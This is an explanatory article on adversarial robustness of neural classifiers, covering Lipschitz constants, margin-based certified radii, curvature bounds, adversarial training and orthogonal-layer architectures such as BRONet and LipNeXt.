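# Smooth networks, bounded outputs and adversarial robustness

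## What are smoothness, Lipschitz constants and bounded outputs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. They added or subtracted 0.007 at every pixel value, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, once GoogLeNet has rescaled the image. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

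Adversarial examples remain a problem after more than a decade of work. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network whose accuracy falls from 94.78% to 0% under attack on the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Some defences try to make the classifier smooth, so that its scores change slowly as the input changes. If a smooth classifier scores the right class well above the others, its answer provably stays the same under small changes to the input. A more specific proposal is to force the network's output onto a sphere of fixed radius. This is meant to make the network smoother and harder to fool, and the reasoning is that an output with limited room to move cannot jump far. To judge whether that follows, we need to distinguish how far the output can move in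 total from how fast it moves when the input changes slightly.

### From input to label

An ordinary classifier works in three steps. The feature extractor, which comprises every layer before the last linear one, turns an input x into a list of numbers z, the feature vector. The last linear layer holds a weight vector W_l and an offset b_l for each class l, and computes a raw score for that class, the logit W_l·z + b_l. The softmax function then turns the logits h into probabilities:

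p_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j)

Softmax turns logits of 5, 3 and 1 into probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. It keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also gets the highest probability and is the network's answer.

The margin is the score of that class minus the score of the runner-up, here 5 − 3 = 2. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for first place, making the margin zero. An attack succeeds when it pushes a correctly classified input over this boundary.

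Whether an input is only "slightly altered" depends on how the change is measured. If δ is the list of changes to the input, its l2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The most common test on these images allows an l-infinity change of 8/255, about 3% of the range. An attacker who changes every number by the full 8/255 produces a change with an l2 norm of about 1.74, so a robustness figure means little without the norm and the radius, which is the largest size allowed.

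### Slope, and why it differs from curvature

A function f is Lipschitz, after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The smallest such L is the function's global Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio over pairs of inputs near a given point.

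The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, shows the difference. It is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so its global constant is 1/4. Among inputs within a distance of 1 from x = 5 the curve is almost flat, and the local constant there is about 0.018. The function x² has no global constant at all, since it gets steeper without limit, yet it has a finite local constant around every point. (Published values deserve some care even for functions this simple. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier papers gave 1 for both the sigmoid and softmax, where the exact constants are 1/4 and 1/2.)

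Strictly speaking, a classifier cannot be Lipschitz, because its answer jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) and other work on the subject therefore apply the term to the function that computes the scores, which changes continuously.

For a function with many inputs and one output, the gradient is the list of slopes along each input. If the domain is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm equals the gradient's greatest length on that domain. A network with several outputs has one gradient per output, and these gradients form the rows of the Jacobian matrix. The gradient's length is then replaced by the Jacobian's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For a single output and input changes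 measured in the l-infinity norm, the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

That last sum explains much about adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear score w·x with n inputs and weights of average size m. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the l-infinity size of the change stays at ε. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by almost 1. In their experiment with handwritten digits, a logistic regression (a linear score followed by a sigmoid) had an error rate of 1.6% when telling 3s from 7s. The corresponding attack with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

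"Smooth" can describe a function with a small slope or one with low curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. The function 1000x has a slope of 1000 and zero curvature, while 0.01·sin(100x) never has a slope above 1 but has curvature as high as 100. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, compute piecewise linear logits, so their curvature is zero at almost every input, however steep the pieces are. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* measures curvature relative to the size of the gradient, so multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every slope ten times larger but leaves the measure unchanged. Limiting how far the scores can move requires a limit on slope, so "smooth" here means having a small Lipschitz constant, and curvature is always called curvature.

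### Where the link to robustness came from

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Battista Biggio and co-workers had independently shown that an attacker can use such examples to evade trained classifiers. Szegedy's group searched for the smallest change to an input that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of photographs "ostrich" after it had classified the originals correctly, using changes that a viewer could hardly see.

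They then looked for a cause in the layers. If one layer stretches differences between inputs by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁ × L₂, and the same rule extends to the whole network. For a linear layer followed by ReLU, the largest singular value of the weight matrix is an upper bound on the stretch. AlexNet's eight layers of this kind had bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product, which leaves out the network's other layers, is nearly 800,000, so these bounds would allow AlexNet to amplify an invisible change enormously.

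Small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples, but Szegedy and colleagues stressed that large bounds do not prove such examples exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training, and a lot of later work on smooth networks builds on this idea.

A layer-based bound can be much larger than the stretching observed on real inputs, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next one stretches most. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a layer-based estimate of 2,510 for AlexNet up to its last convolutional layer. The largest ratio of output change to input change in a sample of actual inputs was 0.00732, more than 300,000 times smaller. A sample can miss the steepest places, so the true constant lies between the two numbers. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant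 and Morgansen, 2021) obtains local bounds that are tighter than the global ones by tracking which units output zero near a given input.

### Four kinds of bounded output

An output is bounded if it stays within some fixed region for every input. Nearly every classifier already has bounded outputs, since softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. GoogLeNet's outputs were bounded in this way, yet an adversarial perturbation still made it classify a panda as a gibbon. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2, so the steepness comes from the layers before it.

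A second way to bound the outputs is to pass each one through tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. The output vector then stays inside a cube. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tried this on the logits and found no gain in robustness, because the inputs to tanh could still grow large.

A designer can also confine the whole vector to a ball of radius R, for instance by shrinking any vector longer than R to length R and leaving shorter ones unchanged. The length still carries information, because a short vector can represent an input that is hard for the network to classify.

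Outputs can be confined to a sphere, usually by normalisation, which divides a vector z by its length. The result, z/‖z‖, always has length 1, so only its direction can distinguish one input from another. Dividing by the length magnifies differences between short vectors, so this step also affects the network's slope. An output or final feature vector with a fixed length like this is called hyperspherical, because a hypersphere is a sphere in any number of dimensions. *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks* uses the sphere as the output space and represents each class by a point on it, called a prototype. The designer places the prototypes far apart before training, and the network learns to map each input towards the prototype for its class.

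More often the sphere enters through the last linear layer. Without the offset b_l, a logit is a product of two lengths and the cosine of an angle:

W_l·z = ‖W_l‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_l

where θ_l is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class l. Give both vectors length 1 and the logit is simply cos θ_l, a number between −1 and 1. The unit-length weight vectors now act as prototypes, and the predicted class is the one whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the features. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, brought this design into work on robustness. They also note that in a layer without offsets the length of z never affects which class wins. So normalising the features of such a network after training would not change a single label, and any benefit has to come from the way the constraint alters training.

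Cosine scores are too small for softmax to produce confident predictions. With ten classes, an input whose cosine is 1 with its own class and −1 with the other nine has the largest possible margin, yet softmax gives the right class a probability of only 45%. Designers therefore multiply the cosines by a scale s before the softmax. At s = 10, the same input gets a probability of almost 100%. Scaling raises the maximum margin from 2 to 2s, but it also multiplies the slope of the scores by s.

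Cosine scores are widely used. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, classifies a picture by comparing the direction of its image vector with the directions of vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP also has adversarial examples.

### Attacks, adversarial training and two kinds of accuracy

Most attacks follow the gradient. The panda's came from a single step: compute how the network's loss (its training error on the correct label) changes with each pixel value, then move every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats this in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

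x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) )

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted input whenever the step has left the allowed region around the original. The attacker may start from several random points in that region and keep the most damaging result. For five test images Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random starts each. The runs ended at different places but at very similar losses, which led the group to conjecture that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They conceded that rare, much worse points could still exist.

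At each step, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network to find damaging versions of the training images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions. It aims to minimise the average, over the training images, of the maximum loss within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, and it kept an accuracy of 46% under their strongest attack. However, the network had no guarantee of robustness, because PGD only approximates the maximum. As Brau and colleagues observe, training therefore minimises something lower than the true worst-case loss.

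Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried so far. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because trying more attacks can only lower it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no permitted change alters the answer. It is a lower bound, because a proof method may fail on an input that is safe.

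Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can differ widely. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines text classifiers under attacks that swap words for synonyms. A Mamba network with ordinary training kept about 50% accuracy under attack, but the proof method, which passes ranges of possible values through the network, certified 0%. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.

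Being able to prove how robust a network is also doesn't mean that the network is robust. For a linear classifier, the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is easy to compute, but where the margins are small, the certified distances are tiny. A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, it may be provably wrong about every image near it, so certified accuracy counts only certified inputs that the network labels correctly.

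## Why does a smooth classifier resist small input changes?

To change a classifier's answer, an attacker has to close the margin between the two highest scores. If the scores change slowly with the input, the attacker must move the input some minimum distance to do this. The margin and the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the scores can change, are enough to calculate this distance.

### The guarantee and its proof

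Let F(x) be the list of scores for an input x, let L be the Lipschitz constant of F in the l2 norm, and let y be the class with the highest score. An attacker adds δ to x.

The score list then moves by some vector Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x), whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The lead of class y over another class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. For a given length of Δ, the lead shrinks fastest if the two scores share the movement equally, with y falling by ‖Δ‖/√2, j rising by the same amount and every other score staying put. That closes the gap by √2‖Δ‖, which is at most √2·L‖δ‖. Every rival trails by at least the margin, so y keeps winning as long as

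‖δ‖ < margin / (√2·L).

The right-hand side is a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves the result in this form and applies it to the logits, before the softmax.

A classifier that outputs logits of 5, 3 and 1 has a margin of 2. The nearest tie is at logits of 4, 4 and 1, a distance of 2/√2, or about 1.41. If L = 1, the logits move no farther than the input does, so the input must move at least 1.41 to reach a tie, and this distance is the radius. If L = 10, the logits can move up to ten times as far as the input, so the radius drops to 0.14.

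Brau and colleagues also give a version of this result for other norms. When both inputs and scores use the l-infinity norm, the √2 becomes 2, because the top score can fall by the full L‖δ‖ while the second-highest rises by the same amount. An l2 radius also implies a smaller l-infinity radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 radius of 1.41 covers every l-infinity change up to 1.41/√3072, or about 6.5/255, which is slightly less than the 8/255 used in the usual test.

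The factor √2 covers the worst pair of scores, but the last linear layer often allows a tighter bound. If the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant L_z, the lead of y over j changes by at most L_z‖W_y − W_j‖ per unit of input change, where W_y and W_j are the two classes' weight vectors. For example, two weight vectors of length 1 that are 60° apart differ by a vector of length 1, so the lead changes no faster than L_z. The designer then has to check every rival class separately, because the runner-up may not be the one that can catch up with the smallest input change.

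### Only the ratio of margin to slope matters

Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the margin in the example from 2 to 20 and L from 1 to 10, so the radius is still 1.41. It has to stay the same because the scaling doesn't change any input's label or move the decision boundary.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note that dividing the scores of any L-Lipschitz network by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same boundary, accuracy and robustness. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in a hundred classes, after assigning the labels at random, so a network can satisfy the constraint and still memorise noise. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) conclude that the Lipschitz constant of the scores is uninformative on its own. They instead measure a classifier's stability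 by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which rescaling does not change.

A function that gives every image the scores 5, 3 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant L of zero, so no attack can change its answer, but it classifies only images of the first class correctly. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their training method would favour constant functions like this if the designer demanded too large a radius.

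They also compared several ways of training a 16-layer network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Two of the methods limited the norms of the layers' weights without also training for a larger margin. Under an attack with an l2 size of 0.5, the resulting networks kept accuracies of 20.4% and 17.9%, no better than the 21.0% of a network with ordinary weight decay. Training for a large margin relative to L gave 55.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two points. The larger margin may not explain all of the improvement, because the new method also accounted for the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers and can cancel a limit on their weights.

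Brau and colleagues show the effect on a single CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image classifier, classifies the image with a margin of 10.2. Moving the image about 0.07 in the l2 norm towards the boundary reduces that margin to zero, an average slope of roughly 146. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image, although its margin, by the formula, is only 0.24 × √2, or about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

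The other network is conclusively more robust than the ResNet on this image, because a change of size 0.07 makes the ResNet fail, while no change within 0.24 can make the other network fail. This is only one image, and the guarantee is modest because it covers l-infinity changes of about 1/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

### Using the slope near the input

The global Lipschitz constant is the classifier's steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from the input in question. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) instead uses the steepest slope near that input.

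Write g_j = F_y − F_j for the lead over class j. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the lead changes by the sum of all the small changes on the way. It therefore cannot fall by more than ‖δ‖ times the largest gradient of g_j on that line. The attacker's direction is unknown, so the bound takes the largest gradient anywhere in a ball of radius R around x. The answer cannot change within a distance of

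min( R, min_j [ g_j(x) / max ‖∇g_j(x′)‖ ] ),

where the maximum runs over all x′ within R of x. The result cannot exceed R because the slopes outside the ball are unknown. A small R caps the guarantee early and a large one lets steeper places in, so the theorem allows whichever R gives the best result. No √2 appears, because g_j is a single number and the bound uses its slope directly.

A classifier with one input shows how much this can help. Suppose its lead is g(x) = tanh(10x), which puts the boundary at x = 0, and the input is x = 1, where the lead is almost exactly 1. The slope is steepest at the boundary, where it is 10, so the global guarantee is 1/10 = 0.1. With R = 0.8, only the slope between 0.2 and 1.8 matters, and it never exceeds 0.71 there. The local guarantee is the smaller of R and 1/0.71, which is about 1.4, so it is 0.8, compared with a true distance to the boundary of 1.

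Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. These transitions determine the global Lipschitz constant, even though most inputs are far from any transition.

In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the local guarantees were on average between 1.4 and almost 8 times as large as the global ones. Some of that gain comes from how they computed the global constant rather than from locality. They multiplied the norms of the layers, which usually overstates the true constant. Their networks also had only one hidden layer. Bounding the gradient over a whole ball takes much more computation with each added layer, whereas a global constant needs computing only once.

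A guarantee for x has to compare x with other inputs, but it doesn't have to compare those inputs with each other. An intermediate option is therefore to take the largest ratio of output change to input change over only the pairs that include x. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) call this the anchored Lipschitz constant in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. For tanh at x = 2, it is below 0.582, while the global constant is 1. If tanh is the lead, using the anchored constant raises the guaranteed distance from 0.96 to at least 1.65. The true distance is 2.

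### What curvature adds

Measuring the gradient only at x and dividing the margin by its length would take much less computation, but it gives no guarantee, because the slope may be larger a short distance away.

Suppose the lead is m at x and its gradient there has length G. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most K per unit of input, so that K bounds the curvature. At a distance t from x, the slope is then at most G + Kt. Adding up these slopes from 0 to r shows that the lead falls by at most Gr + ½Kr², which leaves at least

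m − Gr − ½Kr².

This reaches zero at

r = ( −G + √(G² + 2Km) ) / K,

which is the certified radius that Entesari and colleagues derive. As K shrinks towards zero, r approaches m/G, the distance that the gradient at x alone would suggest.

A classifier with a margin of 2, a gradient of 0.1 and K = 4 has a certified radius of 0.98, although the margin and gradient alone would suggest a distance of 20. Even a gradient of zero would raise the radius only to 1, because the curvature can make the slope steep within that distance. With the same margin, a classifier with a gradient ten times larger, G = 1, but with K = 0.1 has a certified radius of 1.83.

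Reversing the argument gives an upper limit on how far an attacker needs to move. Moving straight down the gradient lowers the lead by at least Gr − ½Kr², which in the last example is enough to bring the lead to zero by r = 2.25. The nearest boundary point therefore lies between 1.83 and 2.25 away. With G = 0.1 and K = 4, the same calculation gives no upper limit, because the slope could level off before the attacker reaches the boundary.

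*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) obtains the same expression for the training loss. It assumes that the loss is approximately quadratic near x, so it estimates the distance to an error but doesn't prove it. Its experiments show how misleading the gradient at x can be. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network, attacked with l-infinity changes of up to 4/255, kept 38.0% accuracy against a single gradient step but only 0.2% against twenty steps of PGD. After some further training on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced the curvature of the loss, the network kept 61.0% accuracy against the single step and 56.9% against PGD, so the single step was almost as effective as the longer attack.

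If the slope has a known limit everywhere, a classifier can be robust in l2 without low curvature, although *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) calls low curvature necessary. For example, 0.01·sin(100x) has high curvature, but its slope never exceeds 1 in size, so the guarantee from margin and slope applies in full. When only the gradient at x is known, the guarantee also needs a limit on curvature, because the slope could be steeper nearby.

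A bound on curvature can also guarantee a larger radius than a known slope limit does. Suppose the lead at x is 2 and changes by at most 2 per unit of input, which guarantees a radius of 1. If the gradient at x is only 0.5, the second-order radius is larger than 1 whenever the curvature bound K is below 3. The method needs a differentiable network. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps where two linear pieces meet, so both gradient and curvature can be zero at x even when a very steep piece lies just beside it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing gradients at two points a finite distance apart.

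### When the guarantee equals the true distance

A two-class classifier can use a single score f. The sign of f gives the class, and the boundary is where f equals zero. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius at x is |f(x)|.

One such function is the signed distance function. Its sign gives the class of x and its absolute value is the distance from x to the nearest input of the other class, so its certificate is exact. Moving x by some amount cannot change that distance by more than the same amount, so the function is 1-Lipschitz. Almost everywhere, its gradient has length 1 and lies along the shortest route to the boundary. Béthune and colleagues observe that a single step of −f(x)∇f(x) therefore reaches the boundary, so the classifier with the best possible certificates for its boundary is also the easiest to attack efficiently.

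Where the slope of a 1-Lipschitz score is less than 1, the score grows more slowly than the distance to the boundary, so the certificate is smaller than that distance. For example, the scores x and x/2 both have their boundary at zero, but x/2 certifies only half the distance. With several classes, the factor of √2 can cause a similar loss. Scores of (x, 0) have L = 1 and tie at a distance of x, but they certify only x/√2. This is because only one of the two scores changes with x. Scores of (x/√2, −x/√2) also have L = 1, and they certify exactly x.

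In principle any two-class boundary has a signed distance function, but writing it down requires knowing where the boundary should go. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) approximates one by training a 1-Lipschitz network to separate real data from artificial points that fill the surrounding space. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) instead uses bounds on curvature. For some inputs, it finds a boundary point and proves that no other is closer to the input.

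Most networks are far from this ideal. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the gap for a small digit classifier with ordinary training. The median certified radius was 0.012, but the smallest successful changes an attack found had a median size of 0.97, about 80 times larger. Most of the gap came from the computed value of L, which was about 40 times the steepest slope they found anywhere. Using the steepest slope found near each input would have increased the certified radius by only another 13%, leaving a factor of 1.8. This breakdown is an estimate because the search could have missed the steepest slopes.

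When they trained the same architecture for a large margin relative to L, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The median certified radius, the typical distance they could prove safe, rose to 1.02. This was larger than the typical distance at which the attack had broken the ordinary network.

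## How are networks made smoother, and how much robustness results?

Designers have two main ways to make a network smoother. They can add a penalty on the network's slope or curvature to the training loss, or build every layer so that it stretches differences between inputs by at most a known factor. A penalty flattens the network around the training images but does not guarantee that it is smooth around new ones. A built-in limit holds for every input, so it gives certified radii, but it also rules out many functions that ordinary networks can learn.

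### Penalising slope during training

With an input-gradient penalty, training minimises the average of

loss(x) + λ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖

over the training images, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A Jacobian penalty acts on the scores instead of the loss. It adds λ times the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian matrix, which pushes down the slope of every score in every input direction.

Adversarial training has much the same effect as an input-gradient penalty, as Helland and VanHoudnos show in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (2021). For a small change δ, the loss at x + δ is approximately loss(x) + δ·∇ₓ loss(x). Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the change that raises this most is the single step used on the panda photograph, which adds ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Adversarial training minimises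 the loss after the attack, so for small ε it approximately minimises

loss(x) + ε‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ stands for that sum. If the attacker's limit is in the l2 norm, the gradient's ordinary length takes its place.

Adversarial training therefore flattens the loss near the training images, but it does not limit the global Lipschitz constant. The approximation becomes inaccurate when ε is large enough for the slope to change between x and x + δ. PGD can follow such changes because it takes several steps, which may be why the adversarially trained network in the experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli's group also had much lower curvature.

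A variant called TRADES makes the flattening explicit. It minimises

loss(x) + β · max D(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where D measures how far the attack moves the predicted probabilities and β sets how much that counts. The added term does not depend on the right label. With a very large β, a two-class classifier tends towards giving every input the same answer.

The loss can have a small input gradient even where the scores are steep. With two classes, if the correct class's score exceeds the other's by g, the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)), and its gradient is as long as g's gradient divided by 1 + exp(g). If g is 10 and its gradient has length 1000, the loss's gradient has length of only about 0.045, yet the decision boundary may be just 0.01 away. Training can therefore reduce an input-gradient penalty by raising the network's confidence, without making its scores smoother.

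Defensive distillation trains one network with a high softmax temperature, which evens out the probabilities, and then trains another to reproduce those probabilities. Helland and VanHoudnos class it as a form of smoothing, but they don't count it among the effective defences, because Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that attacks still succeed against it.

A more recent penalty needs no input gradients. In a region where the same ReLU units stay active, a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) use the pattern of active units to find a few input directions that the network as a whole amplifies, at most one per hidden layer, and penalise the network's response along them.

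They tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Removing these directions from a set of adversarial changes cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%, so the method does find directions that matter. Training with the penalty took about as much computation as adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. The resulting network was as robust as one trained with 40 steps, but only against changes with an l2 length of up to 1.2% of the image's length. Against larger changes, 40-step training did better, which is consistent with the penalty being based only on the slope at the training image.

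### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned their findings about curvature into a training method called CURE. It adds a weighted penalty, which *The Dark Side* (2022) writes as

‖∇ₓ loss(x + hz) − ∇ₓ loss(x)‖².

Here z is a direction based on the gradient and h is a small step. If the gradient barely changes between the two points, the loss has little curvature along z. Computing this penalty takes only one extra gradient, whereas the full matrix of second derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries.

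Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that CURE made networks significantly more robust, to a level comparable with adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, attacks on a CURE-trained network had to make the digits look visibly more like another class. *The Dark Side* applied the method to chip design, where a classifier detects parts of a layout that are likely to print badly, and reported very little loss of accuracy.

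However, CURE gives no certificate and does not penalise a loss that rises steeply in a straight line. Johnson and Rim group CURE with the input-gradient and Jacobian penalties, as less compute-intensive substitutes for the attack used in adversarial training. They observe that adversarial training is the defence that has consistently withstood attacks tailored to it and remains the standard for judging new proposals.

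A designer can also lower curvature by choosing a smooth activation function, the function applied to each unit's output. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Softplus,

(1/k) · log(1 + exp(kx)),

has a slope that rises gradually from 0 to 1 and a curvature of at most k/4. It approaches ReLU as k grows. In adversarial training, a smooth activation makes the gradient change gradually from one PGD step to the next, so the gradient at one point is a better guide to the loss nearby. It also gives the network the derivatives that the second-order certificate needs. But softplus can be as steep as ReLU, so swapping one for the other does nothing to reduce the worst-case slope that the layers allow.

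### The product of layer norms

To get a guarantee, the designer needs an upper limit on L. The simplest is the product of the layers' constants, which Szegedy's group used for AlexNet. For a layer f with constant L_f followed by a layer g with constant L_g, it follows from

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g·L_f‖x − x′‖.

In a linear layer Wx + b, the offset b cancels when we subtract two outputs, so the layer's constant is the largest singular value of W, written ‖W‖. ReLU's constant is 1, so a network with K linear layers and ReLU in between satisfies

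L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

This bound can be very loose when successive layers stretch inputs most in different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Both layers have norm 10, so the bound for the pair is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With four such pairs in a row, the bound grows to 100 million and the true constant is still 1.

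Computing the exact constant instead is impractical. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope at x is the matrix W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this matrix over all the patterns of active units that inputs can produce. A hundred units have about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns. The problem is NP-hard, as Lai, Huang and colleagues note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), so a fast method for every network would also solve many other hard problems quickly, and nobody knows such a method.

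We can tighten the bound without solving the exact problem. The product rule uses the fact that ReLU's slope is never more than 1, but it doesn't use the fact that the slope is never negative. For h(x) = x − ReLU(x), adding the two parts' constants gives 1 + 1 = 2. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, h(x) also equals x/2 − |x|/2, and adding those constants gives ½ + ½ = 1, the exact answer. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) applies this trick throughout a network and proves that the resulting bound improves on the product of the layers' constants.

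### Layers that preserve length

Most designers choose layers for which the product of the layers' constants is a tight bound. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so every layer has a constant of 1. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, but it may be much flatter. A matrix with singular values of 5 and 0.5 ends up with values of 1 and 0.1. After ten such layers, a difference along the weaker direction may be ten billion times smaller, leaving almost no margin to certify. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds a 1-Lipschitz object detector, keeps all the singular values close to 1 to stop gradients from fading.

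A square matrix W whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal. It satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, and preserves the length of every vector. Parseval networks, an early approach, added a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² during training. Brau and colleagues explain that only a few correction steps are practical, and these only bring the weights close to orthogonal, so the bound is not strict.

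Lai and colleagues avoid this problem with a formula that gives an orthogonal matrix whatever the training does. Training adjusts a tall, narrow matrix V freely, and the layer uses

W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

P projects any vector onto the space spanned by V's columns. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P, and P is also symmetric. It follows that

WᵀW = (I − 2P)(I − 2P) = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

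Like a mirror, W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1) unchanged, preserving both lengths. V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square V normally gives W = −I regardless of its entries. The formula also can't produce every orthogonal matrix, so a network relies on several layers to compensate for what one layer cannot represent.

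Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position. Making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues therefore take the Fourier transform of the image and the kernel, which splits the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. They apply their formula to each matrix and transform the result back. This method works for convolutions that wrap around the image's edges, so they add a border of zeros to limit how much opposite sides mix.

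The BRO layer needs no repeated approximation. Some earlier orthogonal layers rely on a series cut off after a few terms or on a repeated numerical procedure, and errors in either can push a layer's constant above 1. BRONet is a network built from BRO layers.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weights orthogonal by changing the training step. Ordinary training adds a small correction to a weight matrix X, which usually destroys its orthogonality. LipNeXt instead multiplies X by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small matrix with Δᵀ = −Δ. The transpose of exp(Δ) is exp(−Δ), which is also its inverse, so exp(Δ) is orthogonal and so is its product with X. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of the series I + Δ + ½Δ² + … usually approximate exp(Δ) accurately enough. After each pass through the training data, the method replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove the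 accumulated error.

LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrapping at the edges, preserves length only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. It also has no attention layers, the main component of most language models. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

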